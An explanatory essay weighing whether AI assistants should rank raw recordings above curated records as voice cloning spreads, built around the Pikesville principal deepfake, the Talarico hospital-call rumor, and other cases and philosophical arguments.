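# Should AI assistants trust raw recordings over curated records as synthetic audio spreads?

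## What recordings and curated records are, and why synthetic audio sets them at odds

When someone asks an AI assistant whether a person really said something, the assistant may find a recording, a written account by someone who looked into it, or both, and the two may disagree. People have long trusted unedited recordings more, because a reporter can misquote someone or leave things out, while a recording captures the words themselves. That reasoning depended on a particular person's voice being hard to fake. Software can now fake one from a few seconds of audio, so a recording may contain words that nobody spoke. People disagree about how an assistant should now rank recordings against written accounts, and a case at a Maryland high school involves most of the difficulties.

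### The Pikesville recording

On 17 January 2024, an Instagram account with about 240,000 followers posted what it presented as a recording of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School outside Baltimore. The voice disparaged Jews, as well as Black students and staff. *Welcome to Fakesville* (Kushner, 2024) reports that the clip reached TikTok and X within hours, and that an activist who was a former pupil of Eiswert's shared it with 900,000 followers and called for him to be fired.

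People had some reason to believe the recording. The voice sounded like Eiswert's and named real members of staff. The school had a wide gap between white and Black students' English results, so it was plausible that a principal would complain about Black students' test scores. Secret recordings have also exposed real misconduct by teachers. But Eiswert denied making the remarks from the start, and the vice principal, whom the voice seemed to be addressing, told a detective that the conversation had never happened. The head of the administrators' union pointed out that the clip seemed to be a dialogue but had only one voice and no school noise in the background.

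The school system put Eiswert on leave and gave his job to two other administrators. Strangers threatened him, and police guarded his house. The authorities took three months to publicly clear him. When a reporter asked why, the superintendent said the school system could not confirm whether the recording was authentic. Eiswert now runs a middle school. He sued the school system, and The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, reported in October 2025 that the parties had settled on undisclosed terms.

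Most of the evidence that exposed the fake had little to do with its sound. CNN's Lake reports in *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language* that someone emailed the clip to three teachers from an anonymous Gmail account. A detective subpoenaed Google, and the account's recovery phone number belonged to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Eiswert, the principal, had been investigating a payment of almost $2,000 to Darien's roommate and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. Police needed nine months to get into Darien's phone. In *‘Life will never be the same’*, Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report that, according to the prosecutors' statement of facts, Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a website, and uploaded a private conversation he had had with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023.

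The forensic evidence is less clear than most accounts of the case suggest. The charging papers cited an expert who had found traces of AI-generated content, and the prosecutor attributed the same finding to Catalin Grigoras, a media forensics specialist at the University of Colorado Denver. But *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, by the lawyer Berman, quotes Grigoras's report to the court as stating that the signal "contains no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". Grigoras did find that the clip could not be an original recording. It had six major breaks, the background noise changed across one of them, and the voice went on for 44 seconds without a breath, though an adult breathes every three to five seconds. He thought that a person had edited the clip by hand, possibly after using an AI tool, and that making it entirely by hand would have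 taken a lot of source material and time. He never had the original file, only links to copies on the web. The audio showed that the clip was not what it purported to be, but establishing how Darien had made it required evidence from his accounts and phone.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, accepting that prosecutors could prove the case but not admitting guilt. Judge Jan Marshall Alexander sentenced him to four months in jail and said of Eiswert, "It is clear that he did not make that recording." The judge also expected much of the community to keep seeing Eiswert differently, whether or not he deserved it.

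### Raw recordings, curated records and the order between them

A raw recording is audio or video that someone offers as an unedited capture of an event, as the Pikesville clip was. The term depends on what people claim about an item, so a fake can also be a raw recording. An authentic recording is one that a device captured from the event it is said to show. Synthetic audio is sound that an AI model has generated or altered, and a voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A single file can mix authentic and synthetic material, and *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), treats AI-modified media as a category between the authentic and the fully synthetic.

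A curated record is an account that someone has selected, checked or edited and takes responsibility for, such as a news report, an official transcript or an encyclopedia article. Judge Alexander's finding that Eiswert did not make the recording is a curated record that directly contradicts the clip.

Curated records have faults too, as the Pikesville case shows. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday after the sentencing said the experts had concluded that the recording was AI-generated, which is more than Grigoras's report to the court supports. The AP was right that the recording was not real, which was what mattered to Eiswert, but it was wrong, or at least too simple, about how people knew that. Institutions can also be slow to correct a record. In a pending lawsuit filed in June 2026, a former assistant principal who is named in the clip alleges that the school system failed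 to correct the record after it had proof that the recording was not real.

An evidence hierarchy is the order in which an assistant prefers kinds of evidence when they conflict. Suppose a parent had asked an assistant on 18 January 2024 whether Eiswert made the remarks, and the assistant had answered yes because there was audio and only a denial against it. That assistant would have been applying a hierarchy with raw recordings at the top. It could not have subpoenaed Google or unlocked a phone, but it might have found corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the item in question. The vice principal's account would have been good corroboration for Eiswert's denial, had it been public.

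### Four questions about any clip

"Is it real?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

1. Is the clip authentic?
2. Who is speaking?
3. Is it complete?
4. Does it show what people claim it shows?

A US civil case from 2026 treated a recording's authenticity and the speaker's identity as separate questions. One party, Burnley, disputed a recorded phone call. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic* (2026) reports that the judge accepted, on evidence that included two sworn declarations, that the recording was authentic and that nobody had materially altered it. The caller's identity required separate evidence. A witness named Walburn testified that he recognised Burnley's voice, and the judge noted that Burnley had declined to deny under oath that the voice was his. A forensic test for synthetic speech would not have settled who was speaking, since a human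 impressionist would pass it.

American courts use the word "authentic" more broadly than we do in the first question. A party has to show that an item is more likely than not "what the proponent claims it is". *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, calls this standard a low bar. A genuine recording of the wrong meeting would fail that test, but in this report it would count as authentic, and the problem with it would fall under the fourth question.

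Completeness matters because a forger does not need AI. A second expert told the Baltimore County police that someone had spliced several recordings together. If the splicer had used only Eiswert's own speech, every fragment would have been a real recording of his voice, but he would never have said the resulting sentence. Milder cases, such as a clip that starts just after the words "my critics say that", are more common and harder to argue about.

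A clip can pass the first three tests and still mislead. It may be years old with a new date on it, or the speaker may have been joking or reading out somebody else's letter. Scott Shellenberger, the state's attorney whose office prosecuted Darien, told Kushner that listeners should make sure that a voice is really the person's and that the words were "really meant to be said the way it was said". No technical safeguard can settle this question. Young and colleagues state that even a valid signed history for a file does not prove its content is true, and that trusting the content still depends on trusting whoever signed.

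### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning starts from a general speech model, which developers train on a very large body of speech and matching text until it can read any sentence aloud in some plausible voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. One version of the model represents each second of sound as 12.5 sets of sixteen numerical codes. The first code in each set carries mainly the content of the speech, and the other fifteen carry acoustic detail. The model predicts the next set from the text and the codes so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, and a decoder turns the codes into sound.

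The sample then makes the output sound like one person. There are two main ways to use it, and *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) offers both. In the first, a speaker encoder reduces the sample to a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the model uses that list as a guide when it generates speech. In the second, the model receives the sample, its transcript and the new text, and generates the new speech as a continuation of the recording. The Qwen Team finds that continuation better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. But in *Alania-2*, a report on a Turkish system, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found that continuation skipped 21.9% of words, against 1.7% when the model used the sample's audio only as a guide. An operator who wants a closer match can fine-tune the model on the target's voice, which took Saygili and colleagues about two minutes. A related technique, voice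 conversion, starts from speech instead of text. Someone says the line, and the software replaces the voice but keeps the words and the delivery.

The Qwen Team says its system needs a three-second sample. Longer samples help, up to a point. In listening tests for *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), people rated the likeness to the real speaker at 3.87 out of 5 when the model had two seconds of audio, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. Saygili and colleagues got their best results with 20 to 30 seconds. Forensic experts were giving larger figures when the Pikesville story broke. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley mentioned 30 seconds in an AFP report that NDTV carried, and Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo mentioned a minute or two, according to Finley (2024), in *An athletic director used AI to fake a high school principal’s racist tirade*. Comparing those remarks with the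 2026 numbers overstates the progress, though, because the Qwen Team cites research systems from 2023 that worked from a few seconds. The bigger change since then is probably in who can get such a system.

In 2024 Kushner paid a commercial service $11 and had a copy of his own voice after a few minutes, with results he called middling. In January 2026 the Qwen Team released its models free, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes many tools for making synthetic content as free or cheap, usable anonymously, and requiring "no technical expertise". Building a cloning system has also become cheaper. Saygili and colleagues trained theirs in about 210 hours on a single data-centre chip, not counting the work of generating its training data. *Adding Voice Cloning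 to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) turned an existing video generator into a voice cloner with one small added component and fairly short training. By automatic measures, its voices matched the real speakers more closely than those of five dedicated cloning systems.

The hardest thing for Darien to find was a sample of the voice he wanted to clone. Politicians' voices are all over the internet, but Darien cloned a school principal's voice from a recording of a private conversation.

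### Why sound is a special case

A forger has less to get right in a sound clip, which needs little beyond a convincing voice, than in a video, where viewers can compare the face, lips, hands, lighting and room with other pictures of the same person or place.

Poor sound quality doesn't make listeners doubt the clip either. People hear voices every day through phone lines, compressed messages and cheap microphones, and they expect a secret recording to sound muffled. Poor quality also hides evidence of how a clip was made. Grigoras testified that someone had added background noise to the Pikesville clip, covering very small details from which he might have identified an AI tool or an editing technique. Degrading audio is easy, and developers do it for innocent reasons. Saygili and colleagues, who were building telephone assistants, ran more than a fifth of their training clips through a simulated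 room, microphone and phone-style compression.

Future forgeries may lack several of the clues that gave the Pikesville clip away. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, tested detection software on speech from three recent generators. One of them, Dia2, produces long conversations with consistent voices, so a forger need not leave out one side of a dialogue. Another, Maya1, adds sighs, laughter and hesitation on request. Singh and colleagues also found that software that catches one generator's output can miss another's.

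Because everyone knows that fakes exist, people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, including recordings of what they really said. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend." Eiswert told the truth when he blamed AI, but a principal who had really made the remarks could have said the same thing.

An assistant needs some policy for answering the next parent's question, and there are three main candidates. Under a policy of recordings first, it believes recorded words over anyone's account of them unless it has a specific reason to suspect the file. Under a policy of curated records first, it prefers accounts that a named person or institution has checked and must answer for, and treats an unvetted clip as a lead to follow up. Under a policy of judging each item by its history, it favors neither kind and weighs a recording or report by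 who made it, when, and what anyone has changed since.

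## The case for trusting raw recordings first

People who favour trusting recordings first think that when a recording and an account of the same event disagree, the account is more often at fault. They can hold this view and still admit that fakes exist and that genuine clips sometimes mislead. US courts have a related preference, generally requiring a party that wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the recording.

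### Recordings as a check on testimony

Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) makes the fullest argument for giving recordings this authority, though Rini, a philosopher, wrote it to warn that they might soon lose it. She starts from testimony, the knowledge people get from what others tell them. Nobody can check most of what they hear. But people who assert something imply that they mean it and know what they are talking about, and anyone who keeps breaking those norms gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Rini argues that recordings support these norms as an "epistemic backstop".

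Sometimes a recording exposes a false account, which Rini calls acute correction. In 1974 Richard Nixon spent months denying that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard it through his own body. The public did not believe him, and he soon left his job.

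Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more. People who know that somebody may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it carefully, even if they are not especially honest. She calls this passive regulation and gives the example of James Comey, the FBI director whom Donald Trump fired in 2017. Comey alleged that the firing was retaliation for his refusal to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. In Rini's view, this helped Comey, because he knew about Nixon's taping system and had to consider that a recording might surface. She limits the claim to public events, because most people still don't expect to be recorded at home.

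Rini draws on the philosophy of photography to explain why a recording should outrank a witness, even though both can be wrong. A painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, much as a report depends on the reporter's. She once suspected something was off about Leo von Klenze's painting of a temple at Agrigento, and a photograph showed her that the view he had painted is impossible. The photograph gave her something close to seeing the temple again, so she could trust it over the painting. Rini holds that audio and video have the same standing. The sensible default is to believe them unless there is a reason not to, which is nearly the recordings-first rule for an assistant.

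Rini's point about regulation extends to AI assistants, though she does not discuss them. If people check claims by asking an assistant that trusts an official's account over the tape, the official has less to fear from the tape.

### What curated records lose

A curated record can have every important word right and still leave out what people are arguing about. In October 2023 the special counsel Robert Hur interviewed President Joe Biden over two days about his handling of classified documents. Hur brought no charges, but he wrote that Biden's memory was poor, and the argument that followed was largely about how poor. Michigan Public, in *Biden sues DOJ to stop release of audio and transcripts* (2026), recounts that the transcripts of the five-hour interview came out in 2024, that Biden withheld the audio under executive privilege, and that the House voted to hold his attorney general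 in contempt over it. An account carried by PBS describes a transcript in which Biden struggled with some dates and showed deep recall at other times, so each party could find support for its view. When the audio became public in May 2025, listeners could hear the long pauses and the faint, halting voice. The recording could not serve as a diagnosis, but it was direct evidence of how Biden had come across, which text could not convey.

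The Justice Department argued in 2024 that releasing the Biden-Hur audio would help deepfakers. In the filing, quoted in The Hill's *DOJ pushes back against release of Biden-Hur audio, citing ‘deepfake’ concerns*, the department conceded that plenty of material for cloning Biden's voice was already available. But it worried that once people knew the real recording was out, it would be easier "to pass off an altered file as the true recording". This argument has some merit, since any clip that purports to be an unreleased recording is suspect. But the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any recording of a well-known person, and a published original gives everyone something to compare an altered copy against. The think tank R Street objected along similar lines in *Potential for AI Deepfakes Tomorrow Does Not Justify Government Secrecy Today*. The department also cited privacy,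 which seems a better reason. In May 2026, Biden sued to block the release of other recordings, of private conversations with his biographer from 2016 and 2017, according to Axios's *Biden files lawsuit in bid to block DOJ audio interview release* (2026).

Editing can also change the meaning of real speech. A week before the 2024 US election, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary with a 12-second clip of Trump's speech to supporters on 6 January 2021, before the storming of the Capitol. Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) reports that the clip joined remarks nearly 55 minutes apart. Trump had told the crowd that they would walk to the Capitol and cheer on members of Congress. The edit put a later line about fighting straight after the line about walking, so he seemed to be urging violence directly.

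The BBC apologised, and its head and its top news executive both resigned, but it denies defaming Trump, who sued in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz let the defamation claim proceed and dismissed a second claim under Florida consumer law. He did not rule on the merits, and another judge has ordered Trump to give a deposition by 11 December, according to *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Headlines still call it a $10 billion case, but Trump had sought at least $5 billion on each claim and only one remains, according to *Federal Judge Keeps Trump’s $5 Billion BBC Defamation Claim Alive* (EconoTimes, 2026). In *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Turley goes further than the ruling by writing that the BBC "must stand trial", since it can still ask the court to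 decide the case before trial.

The full speech was public all along, so anyone could have proved the splice by comparing it with the broadcast. Yet Trump didn't sue until more than a year after the broadcast. A raw recording helps correct a misleading edit only if somebody compares the two. An assistant with access to both can do this quickly, while a person would find it tedious, which is one reason to build assistants that check the recording.

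The Minneapolis police's first statement on George Floyd's death is the strongest counterexample to trusting curated records first. The statement, dated 25 May 2020, was headlined "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". According to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis police cite 'fluid' situation for troubling misinformation* (2020), the police wrote that a suspected forger had "physically resisted" and that officers, after handcuffing him, noticed he seemed to be in medical distress. KRDO's *How Minneapolis Police first described the murder of George Floyd* lists what they left out: that officers had restrained him on the ground, that one had a knee on his neck, and how long it went on. A 17-year-old bystander had filmed it. The officer, Derek Chauvin, knelt on Floyd's neck and back for 9 minutes and 29 seconds, and a jury later convicted him of murder. The police had also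 written that nobody involved used weapons of any type, which PolitiFact rated highly misleading given how Floyd died.

The department's spokesman, John Elder, denied any intent to deceive. Axios reports in *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder* (2021) that he had relied on sergeants who worked in the area and on a computer log with no details about force. He had not watched the body-camera footage, which he said would have meant waiting several hours, and he learned that the statement was wrong when the bystander's video came out. If Elder was telling the truth, he met Rini's norm of sincerity but not her norm of competence.

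If someone had asked an assistant the next morning how Floyd died, an assistant that ranked institutional records first would have answered that he died after a medical incident, because the statement came from a named spokesman for an institution. But the police were describing their own conduct. By the end of that day, Minnesota's attorney general was relying on the video. Ellison (2020), in *Statement from Attorney General Ellison on Death of George Floyd*, wrote that it appeared to show Floyd "vocally pleading for his life". Rini notes in a footnote that recordings have helped marginalised people, whose word others are quick to doubt, confront a disbelieving public. If assistants waited for an institution to confirm each clip, recordings would give these people less help.

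These cases support acute correction much better than passive regulation. The Minneapolis officers had body cameras, but the department still put out a misleading statement. The *Panorama* team cut up a speech that anyone could watch in full. Perhaps there would be many more such failures without recordings, as Rini suspects, but these three can't show how many others the fear of a recording prevented.

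### Transcripts that nobody spoke

Speech-recognition software can write down whole sentences when nobody said anything like them, an error that even careless reporters seldom make. The best-studied example is Whisper, a free model from OpenAI. In a study published in 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority. The Biden interview was full of long pauses, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions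 in recordings with such pauses.

The rates are far higher for recordings that contain no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such clips, often a subtitle-style phrase or a repeated acknowledgment. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on a different set of non-speech clips. The gap suggests the rate depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose. Aparin and colleagues cut their figure from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, which made it slightly less accurate on real speech. The defect can also spread to systems that developers train on Whisper's transcripts; *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* names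 Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper as examples.

The 1% figure is more relevant to an interview, though ordinary conversation might have a lower rate, because many speakers in the collection behind that figure have trouble with language. Even a low rate matters if somebody quotes an invented sentence. This is a particular problem for the case for trusting recordings first, because an assistant that searches a recording through an automatic transcript is relying on an account that no person has checked or answers for. To put recordings first, the assistant would have to go back to the audio before quoting anyone.

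### What xAI told Grok

The clearest published example of a developer building something like this preference into an assistant is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The preference was in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Fortune (2025) reported that a May 2025 version included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In the copy reproduced on an unofficial documentation page, *Grok 4*, that line applies only to controversial questions that need a search, and it follows an instruction to find sources representing all parties.

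According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, xAI told Grok on 11 July to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" and returned to an earlier prompt four days later.

The current wording of the instructions is harder to establish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing Grok's full prompts, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their leading systems. But in September 2026 xAI's public collection showed its last update as 18 November 2025, so it is at best an outdated guide to Grok's current prompts. It was also incomplete in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI updated the collection by hand, and that an official explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts that July quoted a prompt line that had never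 appeared there. He urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically.

None of the lines quoted here mentions recordings. The one about secondary sources comes closest because it implies a preference for primary ones, but primary sources also include official documents and eyewitnesses' posts. People and software easily confuse recordings with other primary sources, as in a Grok 3 answer quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review that dismissed legacy media as garbage and praised X, the social network, as the place for "raw, unfiltered news straight from the people living it". An eyewitness's post is testimony that usually nobody has checked, and under Rini's argument it has no special authority. The answer may have been a fluke, since NBC News could not reproduce it, and a Reuters Institute test of the earlier Grok-2 on German elections found that it overwhelmingly cited official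 sites and mainstream outlets.

### Somebody chose when to press record

An unedited clip still omits what happened before and after it, and whatever the person filming left out of the frame. Rini gives an example that counts against her own position. Abraham Zapruder's home film of the Kennedy assassination helped investigators sort through contradictory eyewitness accounts, but the journalist Max Holland has argued that it also misled them, because they assumed it covered the whole shooting. In Holland's theory, the first shot came before Zapruder turned his camera on. Fitting all three shots into the film's short span produced inconsistencies, which conspiracy theorists seized on. The bystander's video of Floyd also starts late, with him already on the ground, so it could not show whether he had resisted earlier.

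Defenders reply that written accounts have this problem too, that the writer's choices add to it, and that more footage often solves it. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found videos from two angles that showed him doing it. In Minneapolis, the Star Tribune credited private surveillance footage alongside the bystander's video.

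The reply is strong for crowded public events but weak for a secretly recorded phone call, where there will never be a second recording. A defender could reasonably concede part of the point, trusting the recording for the words a person spoke and relying on accounts for what came before them and what the speaker meant.

### How rare fakes need to be

Rini points out that the second Lewandowski video was convincing partly because nobody thought a forger could produce one overnight. Cheap voice cloning removes that assurance for audio, and critics object that trusting recordings first made sense only while fabrication was rare.

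Trusting recordings first makes sense only if fakes are rarer than mistakes in written accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that one clip in 100 is fake, one account in 20 gets the words wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. When a clip and an account conflict and one of them is right, the clip will be right about five times in six. If one clip in five is fake, that falls to about one time in six. The fake rate should be the rate for the kind of clip in question, since an anonymous, career-ending clip like the Pikesville recording is much more likely to be fake than footage of a public speech.

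One answer from defenders is that forgers may do less damage than people fear. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that the technology is not particularly well suited to making believable political misinformation. However, the paper predates the free cloning tools of 2026, and it concerns politicians, who are much better protected than a school principal because many people record and check what they say.

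Defenders can also point out that their rule lets an assistant doubt a file when it has a specific reason, and that the Pikesville clip offered several. This is a fair answer, but the more often an assistant has to look into where a clip came from before believing it, the less useful the default becomes.

Rini writes that giving up on recordings because someone can fake them would be an "implausibly Spartan epistemology" that admits only near-infallible evidence and throws away a great deal of useful information. She was defending past reliance on recordings, however. In 2020 she wrote that it "has been reasonable, even if it will soon cease being so", and she was thinking five or ten years ahead. If the public comes to distrust recordings in general, she expects them to become like paintings, only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made them.

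## The case for trusting curated records first

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks recordings have always been more like paintings than Rini allows. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he argues that what people can learn from a recording depends on the social norms around making and sharing recordings, as well as on the camera or microphone. People who want assistants to put curated records first can argue that if a recording is only as reliable as the practices behind it, an assistant should look for the practices behind any source, which are usually easier to find for a news report than for a clip.

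### Habgood-Coote's reply to Rini

Habgood-Coote replies that the mechanical difference between a camera and a painter, on which Rini relies, was never enough to make photographs trustworthy. People have manipulated photographs since the nineteenth century, and he uses that history to argue that deepfakes are less new than they seem. If trust in photographs had depended on manipulation being impossible, it should have collapsed long ago.

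A 2006 case illustrates the kind of norm that could have sustained trust in recordings. A freelance photographer for Reuters thickened the smoke over Beirut in a picture of an Israeli air strike. Reuters stopped using him and withdrew all 920 of his photographs from its archive, though nobody had shown that most of them were altered.

On this view, easily made fakes are a problem but need not end trust in recordings. Lying has always been easy, and by Rini's own account testimony survives because liars lose their reputations. People could hold those who share recordings to similar standards. Habgood-Coote accordingly thinks that fears about deepfakes reflect wider social problems in how people produce and share knowledge, and that proposed remedies rely too much on technology.

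Habgood-Coote and Rini differ over how much of the old trust in recordings came from norms and how much from the difficulty of faking them. Norms restrain a Reuters photographer, who has a career to lose, much more than someone with an anonymous Gmail account, who until recently could not have faked a school principal's voice. Habgood-Coote's argument is therefore more reassuring about recordings that reach the public through professionals than about clips with no known source. He wasn't proposing a ranking for AI assistants, and someone could accept everything he writes and still trust a well-documented recording over a sloppy report.

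### Who answers for a mistake

The argument for curated records depends on what happens when one turns out to be wrong. A newspaper publishes under its own name, with editors who are supposed to check a story before it runs and readers and lawyers who complain afterwards. The Texas Tribune, a news site in Austin, publishes its corrections policy alongside stories such as Klibanoff's *How Ken Paxton’s allies ignited an anti-Talarico conspiracy* (2026). The Tribune promises to fix an error within the story, explain it on the same page and add it to a running public list. An assistant can use such a list to estimate how often an outlet gets things wrong, though the list shows only the errors the outlet admits.

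The maker of an anonymous clip may lose nothing if it is exposed as fake. In March 2025, a muffled recording spread of what sounded like Vice President JD Vance complaining about Elon Musk. PolitiFact's *Why you should be skeptical of that leaked audio* traced it to TikTok influencers and noted that it came with no details about its context or source.

Even an authentic recording needs somebody to identify it. In April 2026 people shared audio presented as a leaked Justice Department wiretap of Erika Kirk from the investigation of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Media Bias Fact Check (2026), summarising another outlet's work, reported that the recording was real but came from a police investigation, and that the authorities had identified the speaker as a different woman. That information came from the investigators' own records, and an assistant could not have got it by listening more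 carefully.

### Wikipedia's version of the rule

For about two decades, Wikipedia has followed a policy close to trusting curated records first. Its rule against original research requires editors to base articles mainly on reliable secondary sources, meaning published accounts at least one step removed from an event. Editors may use primary sources, which are materials close to the event such as recordings, diaries or statements by someone involved, for plain descriptions that any educated reader could check against the source, but they may not add their own interpretation. The rules are stricter for claims about living people. Editors must immediately remove a contentious claim that has no good source, and an allegation against a public figure needs several reliable sources independent of the people involved.

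The policy limits what editors can cite recordings for. An editor could cite the full recording of Trump's 6 January speech for the words he spoke, but would need a secondary source to write that the BBC's edit misled viewers.

A curated record can also be a primary source in Wikipedia's terms, and this helps answer the other side's hardest case, the Minneapolis police statement about George Floyd. That statement was a curated record, but it was also a primary source because the police were describing their own conduct. A Wikipedia editor should therefore have attributed it to them instead of repeating it as fact. A defender of curated records can make the same distinction and prefer accounts by people who were not involved.

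However, Wikipedia's editors can wait a week for better sources before they include a claim, while someone who asks an assistant about a new clip wants an answer that afternoon.

### The Talarico recording

James Talarico, a Texas state representative, was the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in 2026, running against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. Talarico made no public appearances from 30 September until 9 October, and his campaign said he had the flu. Klibanoff reports that Paxton alleged Talarico was having a mental breakdown. Others then suggested where he was. Caroline Wren, a Republican fundraiser, pointed to a private plane that had flown from Austin to Hamilton, Ohio, and back, and to the Lindner Center of Hope, a mental health hospital that she said was in Hamilton (Pennacchia, 2026, *MAGA's Sweet Dream Of James Talarico Mental Hospital Scandal Dashed*).

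On Sunday 11 October the conservative influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording of a phone call on X and announced that the hospital had confirmed Talarico's discharge. The caller was another influencer, Rhein Amacher. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim* (2026) includes a transcript. A man asks, "Ok, so nothing for James Talarico?" A woman looks, then tells him, "Looks like he was just discharged this evening." She confirms that the caller has reached Lindner, and when he asks whether it is in Hamilton, she says it is in Mason.

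The claim that Talarico had been a patient at the centre was false. The centre said he had "never received treatment" from it, and Talarico wrote that he had never been to Ohio. The Associated Press (Goldin and Bedayn, 2026, *FACT FOCUS*) and FactCheck.org (Gore, 2026, *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor*) both called the posts false. PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

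X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number, so the links in these articles show how quickly the story rose and fell. Pennacchia dates the clip to Saturday, but its ID number and Lead Stories both date it to Sunday.

| Texas time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 9 October | Talarico appears at the Austin City Limits music festival, and the Texas Tribune reports it |
| Saturday 10 October, evening | The supposed discharge |
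| Sunday 11 October, 12:05 p.m. | Sortor posts the 47-second clip |
| 1:24 p.m. | Elon Musk responds with two exclamation marks |
| 4:01 p.m. | Another right-leaning influencer, apparently Tony Ortiz, posts the full call |
| 6:47 p.m. | The Lindner Center posts its denial |
| 8:21 p.m. | Talarico shares the denial |
| Monday 12 October, 4:33 p.m. | Goldin and Bedayn's fact-check appears |

The centre's denial came six hours and 42 minutes after the clip, when the claim had already spread widely. Political Wire's *Republicans Promoted a False Rumor About Talarico* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that a post making the claim had drawn millions of views by Sunday. White House officials also repeated the story. Klibanoff reports that because it kept spreading after the denial, Talarico gave the Times footage from his home security cameras to help prove where he had been.

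### What the dates could settle

The most useful early evidence against the claim was published two days before the clip. *James Talarico conspiracies have embarrassed MAGA influencers* (Ahmari, 2026) reports that Amacher put the discharge on Saturday evening. But Talarico had been at a festival in Austin on Friday, and Pennacchia reports that he was at a Kacey Musgraves concert on Saturday, at about the time he was supposedly leaving a hospital in Ohio. This reasoning works equally well whether the woman's voice was synthetic, she was a real employee who made a mistake, or someone had edited the call.

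The dates alone don't disprove every version of the claim, which most accounts overlook. Sortor wrote that the discharge was "earlier this week", which is vaguer than Amacher's version. On Sortor's version, Talarico could have been discharged on Thursday and attended a festival on Friday. To rule that out, an assistant would have needed the centre's denial, which covered any date. Some of Talarico's opponents replied that he might have been admitted without receiving "treatment". That reading of the denial was strained, and it didn't explain how he could have been in Austin.

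It isn't clear whether any of the voice was synthetic. Pennacchia writes that other users, and then she, ran the audio through detection software, which flagged the part where the woman mentions the discharge. Amateur checks on a compressed copy from social media are weak evidence. Lead Stories describes a man speaking with a woman and relies on the denials, without calling her voice fake. The AP and the Tribune also reject the claim without needing to settle whether the voice was synthetic. Ahmari treats the recording as a real call to a real employee. In that account, the employee kept asking for a passcode, Amacher eventually offered what he claimed was a random four-digit number, and she then told him about the discharge.

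The full call badly undermined the clip. By Pennacchia's account, the woman spent nearly six minutes unable to find Talarico in the system, while the caller insisted that he had been there and suggested that he might have been discharged. In the short version, she seems to discover the discharge herself. A careful listener might have suspected that the beginning was missing, since "so nothing for James Talarico?" is an odd way to open a phone call. The same evening, in *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call*, Vespa (2026) warned readers of the conservative site Townhall that the longer recording might give a different impression.

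A longer recording helped to discredit a shorter one, which is a fair point in favor of trusting recordings first. But an assistant would have needed a reason to look for a longer version, and the report from the festival provided one. On Sunday afternoon, an assistant that trusted curated records first could have told a user that no independent source had confirmed the claim and that Talarico had appeared in Austin on Friday. By evening, it could have called the claim false.

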